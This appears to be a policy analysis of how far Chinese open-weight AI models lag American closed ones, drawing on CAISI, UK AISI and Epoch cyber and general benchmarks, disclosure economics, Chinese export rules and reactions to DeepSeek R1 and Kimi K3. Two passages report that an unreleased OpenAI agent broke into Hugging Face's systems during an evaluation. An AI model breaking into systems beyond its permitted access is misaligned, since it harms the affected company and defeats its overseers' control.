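For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI dropped the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, added a second current cybersecurity test and refitted its statistical model. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored within about two points of V4 on all seven tests outside cybersecurity and did better on the cybersecurity test CTF-Archive, with 39% against 32%. Yet CAISI had placed V4 level with GPT-5 from August 2025, a lag of eight months, and it placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 from December, a lag of six. GLM-5.2's better cybersecurity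 score accounts for some of the four-month gap between those two GPT models. The removal of ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's worst tests, probably accounts for some of the rest.

Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI tested every model with the same simple program for using a computer and the same token budget. Developers train their models to work inside more elaborate coding tools, such as Claude Code, and the models do better there. For example, tests with simple set-ups suggest that AI cannot yet translate a large program into another programming language, although an AI had recently done so for Bun, a widely used programming tool. Brand and Lambert would test each model with the tools and instructions that suit it best.

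CAISI chose a common set-up to make its comparisons fair, and better tools would not obviously help Chinese models more than American ones. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones than the tests suggest, while Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead than the tests suggest. But a common set-up shows only how models compare under equal conditions, and a worst-case planner wants to know the most a rival could do with its model.

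Comparing models at equal token budgets also leaves out differences in price. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran long cyberattack exercises with a limit of 100 million tokens. One run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4, so a user with a fixed budget could run V4 about seventy times for each run of Opus.

### Other estimates of the lag

UK AISI published its own measurements in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The research group Epoch AI has measured the lag several times, on a general index and on cybersecurity alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the latest cybersecurity result, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the others. The table compares these measurements with CAISI's results and Raschka's figure of about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

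| Source and date | Open model | What the tests cover | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro | Five subjects | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General index | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four subjects | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 |
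| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 3 |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from testers measuring different things. When CAISI and UK AISI both measured GLM-5.2's cybersecurity ability, they agreed, even though they used different tasks. Both found it about as good as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

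The lag that UK AISI measured depended on the length of the task. Its short tasks each test one skill, and each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks. Its simulated networks require a model to plan and carry out a whole attack, which in one case has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the networks. V4 lagged by five months on the short tasks, and on the networks it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not the best even when new. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these exercises. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill or just loses its way in a long task.

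Raschka's estimate of the lag depends on the choice of dates, even when the models and their score stay the same. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because Raschka kept counting until a better open model appeared. Moonshot had also been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, as Willison (2026) reported that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Counting only to that date would give a lag of 52 days.

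How a model compares with its rivals also depends on the index. Artificial Analysis, the firm whose scores Raschka used, publishes one index for comparing models over time and another for comparing new releases. K3.1 Pro was level with Fable 5.1 on the first but two points ahead on the second, where only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than K3.1 Pro.

A lag in months also depends on how fast the leading models improve. Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed by an average of 8 points on its general index in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI placed V4 at GPT-5's level when GPT-5.5 was the best American model it had tested. The two groups thus found capability gaps of roughly the same size, on different scales, but one reported a lag of four months and the other eight. When the leading models improve in sudden jumps, an open model can be far behind a system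 that is only a few months newer.

A short lag also does not mean that a model is useful. Raschka's method gives fairly similar lags for DeepSeek's R1 (130 days when its weights came out in January 2025) and Kimi K3 (95 days in July 2026). Yet SemiAnalysis holds that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that customers pay Anthropic for. Lambert (2026) similarly argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number for the gap does not show which abilities the models have.

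### What weights add to access through a service

Testers can also measure a model through its developer's service, but this can limit which tests they can run, as happened with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot offered K3 as a service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its cybersecurity skills on 23 July, without waiting for the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that they could run only a selection of their tests because of how K3 was hosted.

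K3's overall cybersecurity rating therefore depends on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and has a wider margin of error than the other models' ratings. K3 scored 32% on that benchmark, while the top American models averaged 76%. Shen (2026) reported the 32% as K3's "overall score" in the *South China Morning Post* article *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, but the headline figures did not make clear that the score came from a single benchmark. On the 32-step simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29.

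The limited test still showed that K3 was clearly below the best American models and above GLM-5.2, which scored 24% and reached step 11. But the two institutes did not estimate a lag in months, and they could not assess K3 on subjects other than cybersecurity. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests on K3 once the weights were released.

Testers who have a model's weights can run any tests they like for as long as they can pay for the processors, without the developer finding out. If they use the developer's own service instead, the developer can see the test questions, and might train on them or recognise that an evaluation is under way. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from a public website, and never contacted Z.ai's service. It warned that testing the service might give different results, especially on safeguards, because a service can have extra filters that the weights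 lack.

Testers who run a model themselves can make mistakes in setting it up. CAISI had to choose between two versions of GLM-5.2, and it chose the one that stores its numbers less precisely to save memory, because Z.ai appeared to use that version for its own customers. It also found that scores on the mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without the instructions that Z.ai recommends. As with V4, CAISI checked its set-up against the developer's published results, which are useful for this purpose even to a tester who does not trust them.

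Measurements of the same model still differ slightly. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 21% on the exploit-writing benchmark in early July, and the joint assessment two weeks later measured it at 24%, although the model had not changed.

Only someone with the weights can change the model itself. A tester who has them can train the model further on a particular skill, or remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and then see what it can do. This would be the most useful test for someone planning for the worst case, because a hostile user could make the same changes. But CAISI did not test any such version of GLM-5.2, and treats its results on misuse as a minimum. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. When V4 refused a task, its testers only asked again a few times.

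Open weights also let many parties test the same model without asking permission. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cybersecurity skills on 17 September 2026. Anthropic's assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), followed twelve days later and concluded that the model had strong abilities of the kind Anthropic had first seen in its own Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch published its estimate in October. Japan's AI Safety Institute released its results on 30 October and found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in how people see its models, so it matters that others could check Anthropic's findings.

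### What Chinese developers can measure

Chinese developers also measure American models, usually to advertise their own. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 465* that when Moonshot announced K3, it said the model "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but beat the others it had tested. Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks. In October, Moonshot's own tests showed K3.1 Pro about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, found similar results, giving K3.1 Pro 55 points, Opus 5.5 58 and GPT-6 Astra 53.

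CAISI's results gave less support to Z.ai's comparison, which placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench and 12 points below Opus 4.8 on the public benchmark SWE-Bench Verified.

Chinese observers can use the same published scores as everyone else. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, uses Artificial Analysis scores to argue that K3.1 Pro would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. It also credits K3 with reducing the lag from more than a year to about four months. A lag of more than a year is much larger than most Western estimates.

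American testers can examine the strongest Chinese models more closely than Chinese testers can examine the strongest American ones, because they can run the Chinese models on their own machines. Chinese testers can do the same with Amazon's Ergo or OpenAI's older open model, gpt-oss, but they can use the strongest American models only as customers. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models that the public cannot get, with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. A customer who runs the same tests will meet more refusals and may conclude that the models are weaker than they are.

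If measurement does calm rivals, it should currently calm Washington more than Beijing. China's developers can tell from prices, products and published scores that the American models are good, but they cannot inspect the models themselves to measure how good they are.

### How much uncertainty remains

For V4 Pro, the estimates a careful planner would take seriously run from 3 months (DeepSeek's low figure) to 8 months (CAISI's). If the planner gives that range a 90% chance of containing the truth, the standard deviation is 2.5/1.645, or about 1.5 months. The worked example of worst-case planning assumed a standard deviation of 2 months after testing, which looks about right or slightly pessimistic.

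It may also be too optimistic, because the estimates share some faults, and averaging does not remove an error common to all of them. Most of the estimates draw on the same few dozen benchmarks, and many benchmarks are poor. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, called three flawed and could not judge the other four for lack of information.

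The shared faults also do not cancel out for a planner who fears the worst. Simple tools, limited budgets and badly run copies all make a model look weaker than it is. Training on public tests makes it look stronger, but held-out tests can catch that. The planner should therefore treat a competent tester's result as the minimum the rival has reached, and add a margin for what a more determined user could achieve.

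Testers agree even less about whether the gap is growing. CAISI's trend lines show the American lead widening, and the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap had grown since R1. Epoch's general estimate rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. But in cybersecurity, UK AISI found that the gap had shrunk, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. A government could find evidence here that its lead is safe or that it isn't, though the results are compatible, because open models could be catching up in cybersecurity while falling behind in other subjects.

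All of these lags measure how long ago closed models were as capable as the best open model is now, but a planner wants to know how long the rival will take to match today's best models. UK AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cybersecurity that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A rival might take four months to match those jumps, or twelve, or it might already have a private model that does, and nobody can find out which by testing the weights it has published.

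## What open release leaves hidden

A published model shows only a minimum level of capability, because the company that made it may have a better one it hasn't released. A rival planning for the worst case has to estimate the upper limit from other evidence.

The missing maximum can undo much of the calm in the worked example of worst-case planning, where tests left the planner with a worst case of a rival 2.7 months behind. If the planner cannot rule out an unreleased model four months better than the one it tested, the worst case becomes

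2.7 − 4 = −1.3 months,

which means a rival slightly ahead. The test has still helped, because the planner had started with a worst case of a rival 3.9 months ahead. It stops helping only if the planner fears a hidden lead of 6.6 months or more.

An openly released model shows the minimum its developer could do when it trained the model, with whatever help it had. A company that trained on a competitor's outputs may not be able to do as well alone.

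### Unreleased and military systems

Developers do hold back their best models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes how Anthropic held back Mythos, which had found long-standing flaws in widely used software, including the OpenBSD operating system. The company announced what the model could do, gave access only to organisations it trusted, and later developed a weaker version for the public. According to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), outsiders learned about an unreleased OpenAI agent in July 2026 when it broke into systems at Hugging Face during an evaluation.

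Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but they probably have less reason to hold them back. Webster notes that open release helps Chinese startups attract investors and staff, and that they lack the chips to serve large numbers of users while also training the next model. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro only twelve days after it began selling access. But outsiders cannot see how long Moonshot had used the model internally before it went on sale, or what it was already training by then.

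Military AI systems are among those a foreign government would most like to inspect, but they are the least likely to appear in any release. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that China proposed new export rules in October 2026 that would ban companies from exporting AI agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

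Rendall and colleagues write that military planners fear AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. Either would weaken a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attacker. Rendall and colleagues reply that mistaken fears of a first strike could still make states quick to fire in a crisis. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Rivals cannot settle any of these worries by testing a public coding model.

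### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

A model's weights don't record what hardware produced them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of breaking US export controls by developing Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips. The accusation was still unresolved at the end of July, around the time Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly addressed it.

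A tester can make a rough estimate of the computing power behind a model, but only with the developer's help. The usual rule is that training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token of text. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, and the company reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

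Anyone can check the number of parameters against the published model, but the number of tokens comes from DeepSeek's technical report. The report is also the source of the best-known figure about the company, a training cost of about $5.6 million. That figure is based on an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each of DeepSeek's Nvidia H800 processors.

| Stage | Processor-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
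|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Training after that | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek wrote in the same report that the total covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the 2,048 processors the company used for this model.

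The figure is believable for the work it covers, because it implies an ordinary processing speed for a large training run. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the processor-hours of main training gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each processor, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

When R1 made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, many commentators mistakenly compared the $5.6 million reported for training V3 with the entire budgets of American laboratories. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, replied that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that measure DeepSeek had spent several times less, which is impressive but far from the ratios of a hundred or more then being claimed. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in processors over its history.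 DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, which is easy to misread in the same way because it excludes the cost of V3, the model R1 started from.

Anyone who took $5.6 million to be DeepSeek's total cost overestimated its efficiency and underestimated its resources. These errors matter to planners because a company that could match the leaders for that amount would have many imitators, and controls on chip exports would hardly slow it down. A company with half a billion dollars of processors is a more familiar kind of competitor, and its next model depends partly on whether it can buy more. Testing the weights could not correct either error, since benchmark scores don't show how much a model cost to develop.

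Open releases also leave the pace of research hidden. Outsiders could see that Moonshot published K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in November, but not how many experiments it ran in between or how many failed. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI coding agents already do crucial work in AI engineering. If a laboratory's best private model speeds up its research, its lead can grow between releases without any outward sign.

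### When silence means weakness

According to an argument from economics, none of this secrecy should last. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, developed it independently in 1981. It concerns a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it at no cost.

Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay 50, so any seller with a product better than 50 would gain by proving it. Buyers would then realise that the sellers who remained silent were all below 50 and would pay them only 25, so everyone above 25 would disclose too. This would continue until only the worst seller had nothing to gain from disclosure, and buyers would rightly take silence as a sign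 of low quality.

If this held for AI, every developer would publish its best model for fear of seeming to have a worse one. Testing the published model would then reveal the developer's full capabilities rather than only a minimum, and rivals would not need spies.

The result depends on disclosure being free, and for a strong AI model it is not, because an open release also gives the model to competitors. Suppose that laboratories above 80 would lose more by giving away their model than any reputation could repay, while for the others release is still free. The strongest laboratories then stay silent, and so do weak ones that can hide among them. If buyers value a silent laboratory at *m*, every laboratory between *m* and 80 publishes, and those below *m* or above 80 do not. For the buyers to be right on average, *m* has to satisfy

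*m* = (*m*² + 100² − 80²) / (2(*m* + 20)),

which gives about 43. Silence now comes from laboratories below 43 and from those above 80, and nearly a third of the silent laboratories belong to the top group. An investor might reasonably value a silent laboratory at 43. A worst-case planner has to treat it as a possible 100.

Grossman and Milgrom also assume that buyers know the seller has something to disclose, but a laboratory that stays silent may not have finished anything new. A partial release is even harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether a developer has published its best model or its second-best.

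Research on innovation races supports the view that a rival's silence is hard to interpret. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms working on a two-stage project, where neither knows whether the first stage can be solved. A firm that solves it can announce the solution and collect a reward, but the other firm can then use the solution to start the second stage. The firm can instead keep quiet and work on the second stage alone, at the risk that the other firm also solves the first stage and claims half the reward. Each firm pays to stay in the race and can leave without the other noticing.

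In the only symmetric equilibrium, firms announce early successes, hide later ones, and give up if they have found nothing after a long time. A firm that succeeds late keeps quiet because its rival, having heard of no success, may soon conclude that the problem can't be solved and leave.

When firms hide successes, a lack of news tells their rivals less, as a hypothetical example shows. Two firms each start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the first stage can be solved, and that if it can, each firm would solve it at a rate of 0.5 a year. If both would announce a success at once, a year without news lowers their confidence to 27%, and a second year lowers it to 12%. If they begin to hide successes after the first year, and the second stage would take four years on average, a second year without news lowers their confidence only to about 17%, because the rival may have succeeded without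 announcing it.

The motive in this model fits AI poorly, because no leading laboratory seems likely to quit over a few quiet months. The order of the phases also depends on the assumptions. Song and Zhao cite a model by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which a discovery gains value as its owner waits, so firms hide results at first and disclose them once they have matured. In other work they review, firms disclose results to show their strength or commitment, or to scare off cautious competitors. Developers may therefore release a strong AI model in order to impress the rivals who download it.

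### Alibaba's choice and Beijing's draft rules

Alibaba's releases show how hard it is to infer anything from a company's decision to withhold a model. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 series only through its own service. A competitor who assumed that the best open Qwen 3.6 model was Alibaba's best would have underestimated the company's capabilities. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its top "Max" models and sought a share of the revenue from other companies that host them.

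Webster thinks Alibaba most likely kept the model closed for commercial reasons. Alibaba is a large cloud provider, so unlike a startup, it has the machines to serve many customers, and it wants to sell them other services. Nothing about the episode suggests that the model was weak or that Alibaba thought it was dangerous. The model was only partly hidden, because foreigners could still test it as customers.

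A government could keep more hidden by restricting what its companies release. In July 2026 China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that the talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and that concern about American models such as Mythos had made the authorities more anxious to protect Chinese ones. Nine days after the news broke, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source, and called for monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI secure.

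The draft rules followed on 16 October. They would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted technology exports, and companies had to begin registering certain transfers that same day. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and excluded access through apps, websites and other online services from the rules. The rules would not cover technology that is already public. Comments closed on 15 November, and final rules were to follow.

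The limits depend mostly on data, use and scale. The draft would ban the export of models trained on what the state classes as "core data" and restrict the export of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. According to Stan's summary, a post from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV also gives thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models. V3's training used about a thirtieth of that number of operations. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is well over the size threshold.

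So far the rules do not seem to have stopped anyone. Within a week, the same CCTV-linked account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and could release models openly and license them abroad. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro while the consultation was still open. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the largest open model in the world, which would put it over the size limit too. State media would be unlikely to celebrate a release the government meant to prevent.

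The rules could still change what foreign rivals can learn from a download. Until now, foreign testers have seen whatever Chinese companies found profitable to publish. Under a licensing system, they would see only what companies wanted to publish and officials approved, while the officials would learn about the rest. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, quotes with approval an executive at a solar company, whose industry the same draft covers. He or she told the newspaper that the policy opens up mature technology and safeguards advanced technology. If officials treated AI models the same way, an open release would show foreign rivals roughly what China could do some time earlier.

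Webster doubts that Beijing will go that far soon. The government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so it evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable. He expects officials to step in only when dangers they cannot reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and reputational gains. A Chinese model that helped someone make a biological weapon or caused a disastrous cyberattack might persuade them, but they could also respond by removing dangerous material from training data or requiring models to refuse certain requests.

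### Who can watch whom

American testers can run China's best published models on their own machines, but Chinese testers can use America's best models only as customers. This access can reassure American officials who fear that China has secretly overtaken the United States with a commercial model, because the strongest Chinese laboratories keep publishing models that trail the American ones.

Open release does less for American officials who fear a secret Chinese state programme. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. A free coding model from Moonshot will not reassure anyone who believes China has begun its own, since a secret programme would publish nothing.

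China's fears are harder to ease through open release, because the models that worry it are closed. AsiaOne reports that Mythos alarmed Beijing and led Chinese companies to seek similar models of their own. To calm such fears, the United States would have to publish its strongest models. Those models would also help Chinese developers most, so leading American developers have the most reason to keep them closed.

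Beijing has one advantage as a follower. Several Chinese experts told Webster that if AI systems turn out to be dangerous in unexpected ways, the Americans will probably find out first. Webster follows the common view in Silicon Valley that the American lead is roughly six months. Chinese officials may think this gives them time to see an accident in America and then either block a similar model at home or allow its release with a specific safeguard.

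Seeing the leader's accidents can ease a follower's fears in a way that testing cannot, because an accident shows what can go wrong with a model of a given strength, while a benchmark score shows only how strong the model is. A follower that expects such a warning has less reason to fear what it is building, though it could also become careless about its own precautions and leave the leader to discover the dangers.

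However, a country that is behind in AI can learn from the leader's accidents only if it hears about them. The world heard about OpenAI's agent because it broke into another company. Beijing would learn nothing from an accident that stayed inside an American laboratory unless the laboratory chose to report it. The advantage of being behind also shrinks as Chinese models improve, because a country cannot count on others to meet every danger first in fields where it leads. Within a day of its launch, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to pass Anthropic's Fable 5 on a leaderboard for designing web pages.

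### What a model is for

Even if none of this were hidden and each side could test every model the other had, neither would know what the other meant to do with them. Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma eases when states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A state that wants only to be safe can then buy defensive weapons without frightening its neighbours, and a state that plans to attack has to buy offensive weapons, which reveal its plan.

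The difference between offensive and defensive weapons is often unclear, even for ordinary weapons. Jervis pointed out that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences to cover its advancing troops, although anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive.

A general-purpose AI model reveals less about its maker's intentions than a missile does. British and American testers measured how well GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, could attack computer networks, but Hugging Face used the same model to help defend itself when OpenAI's agent broke in. A model that finds flaws in software is equally useful for repairing and exploiting them, so even an unusually high score on such a test would not show which use its maker intended. Webster adds that the threat also depends on the user. Anthropic's experts found the flaws they reported with a new model, years of experience and a great deal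 of computing power, and a tester who examines the model sees neither the experience nor the computing power.

Publishing a model gives a little evidence about a government's intentions. A government planning a surprise cyberattack with a particular model would be foolish to release it first, because its targets could use the model to find and fix their weak points. But this applies only to the published version. Once the weights are out, any government, including the one that allowed the release, can train its own copy further on secret data without telling anyone.

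## How firms and governments reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two Chinese companies released models sooner than most Americans had expected. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. If open release calms rivals, we would expect Americans to have been less afraid after each release, and perhaps to have spent less, restricted less or talked more. We would expect the opposite if open release alarms rivals.

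The reaction to R1 is a slightly unfair test of the reassurance argument, under which a release calms only a state that had overestimated its rival or was very unsure about it. Many Americans had underestimated China in January 2025, so both camps would have predicted some alarm. K3 is a better test because many observers underestimated China before the release and overestimated K3 just after it, until a government evaluation corrected them.

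### The week after R1

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, estimated that the United States led China in AI by two or three years. By December he thought China had caught up remarkably in six months. Specialists had some warning of R1, because DeepSeek had previewed it in November and published V3, the model it was built on, in late December.

DeepSeek released R1's weights on 20 January 2025. Investors hardly reacted for a week. Then DeepSeek's free app reached the top of Apple's American download chart, and on 27 January Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, or almost $600 billion. This was the largest one-day loss for any American company up to then.

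Anyone with suitable hardware could have tested R1 from the day it was released. Investors reacted only after the app became famous, and many misread the $5.6 million training cost as DeepSeek's whole budget. The most dramatic reaction to R1, the sell-off of Nvidia's shares, therefore had little to do with an accurate measurement of the model. Investors sold because they expected American companies to need fewer chips, so they were also betting that the AI race would not speed up.

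R1 did not slow investment by Meta or Alphabet, Google's parent company. Meta had planned to spend $60–65 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and by July it had raised that to $66–72 billion. Alphabet raised its planned spending from $75 billion to $85 billion. Both companies had growing demand from customers to meet, so the increases do not show that R1 made them hurry.

Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a "wake-up call for our industries". The Sputnik comparison is only half right, because Americans learned in 2025 that their lead was smaller than they had thought, not that they were narrowly behind, as they had learned in 1957.

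Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more careful estimate in an essay that January. He judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older, and he did not think DeepSeek had changed the economics of AI. Yet he concluded that the United States should enforce its limits on chip exports more strictly. He is an example of a leader who measured a rival fairly accurately and responded by trying to protect a narrow lead. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it is hard to separate his fear from his company's interest.

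### Policies before and after R1

Several American measures from early 2025 look like answers to R1 but were under way before it.

| Measure | Date in 2025 | Link to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide limits on exports of AI chips | 13 January | None, since the Biden administration issued them a week before the release |
| Stargate, a data-centre project of up to $500 billion | 21 January | None, since its backers had planned it for months |
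| Trump's order to write an AI action plan | 23 January | Probably none, since he signed it before the market fell |
| Bans on DeepSeek's app on government devices | From late January | Direct |
| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | April | Partial, since officials had considered it under Biden |
| Support for open models in the AI Action Plan | July | Probable, though the policy had older roots |

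The clearest effect of R1 was that governments banned DeepSeek from their devices. The US Navy warned its staff not to use it within days of the release, and Texas and other states followed with bans. They mainly feared that the app would send users' data to China. Running the weights on an American server doesn't send data there, so the bans were a reaction to DeepSeek's service more than to its open model.

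US policy on Nvidia's H20 chip is harder to interpret as a reaction to R1. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the limits on exports to China. R1 gave critics a new reason to stop sales of the chip, because reasoning models need many chips to run as well as to train. The administration began to require licences in April, then said in July that it would grant them. R1 was still as capable in July, but trade negotiations with China had progressed.

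The AI Action Plan says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become standards around the world. R1 showed that the standard might be Chinese, but it did not create the policy, since an agency of the Commerce Department had already advised in July 2024 against restricting open weights. Eleven days after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. A rival's open release had thus encouraged more open releases, but as a way to win users rather than to reassure anyone.

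The plan also made CAISI responsible for assessing American and rival systems. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in the autumn, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek trailed far behind. Although the result was reassuring, Lutnick used it to warn against relying on foreign AI and didn't suggest that American companies could slow down.

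R1's release did not lead to official talks between the United States and China. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes that the two countries held no official talks on AI between May 2024 and the summer of 2026, a period that includes the release. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China signed a joint declaration on AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign, and Vice President JD Vance warned other countries against working with authoritarian regimes.

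### The surprise of Kimi K3

Strong Chinese models had become less surprising by 2026. DeepSeek V4, released in April, did not shock markets as much as its predecessor, according to Fortune (2026). That fits the idea that rivals react to how much a model differs from what they expected, and not simply to how strong it is.

K3 surprised people anyway. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution writes in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) that many had expected China to need months, if not more than a year, to match Anthropic's Mythos. Many outside China had also doubted that its companies could train models with trillions of parameters on Chinese hardware. K3 suggested that the gap was much smaller than they had thought.

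Public evidence could have prepared the people whom K3 surprised. Earlier that month, the US government's CAISI had placed GLM-5.2, another Chinese open model, only six months behind the leading American models. Most of those people do not seem to have heard about this finding. Reassuring test results also cannot change the minds of people who do not hear about them.

Many observers then overcorrected. On the day Kimi K3 launched, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington and concluded that America's lead was shrinking by the month. It also cautioned that K3 had been available for only hours and that nobody could yet inspect the weights. Two days later, *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that the model had surprised the American industry.

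People took Kimi K3 as support for views they already held. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) collected the first reactions. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said K3 showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned against regulation. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, contrasted the trillion dollars American companies were spending with what was being spent in China. Analysts cited in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) thought K3 showed the limits of chip controls.

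Much of the alarm was about profits. Chan estimates that Chinese open models offer about 90% of the capability of American ones at a fraction of the price, which threatens OpenAI's and Anthropic's plan to recover their costs through fees. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that K3 "commoditizes frontier models". K3's price advantage was smaller than Chan's estimate suggests, since Axios put its price at roughly $12 per million tokens, close to that of Anthropic's mid-range models. A company that fears for its revenue may develop faster, but it may also find it harder to raise money for its next model.

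### The distillation dispute

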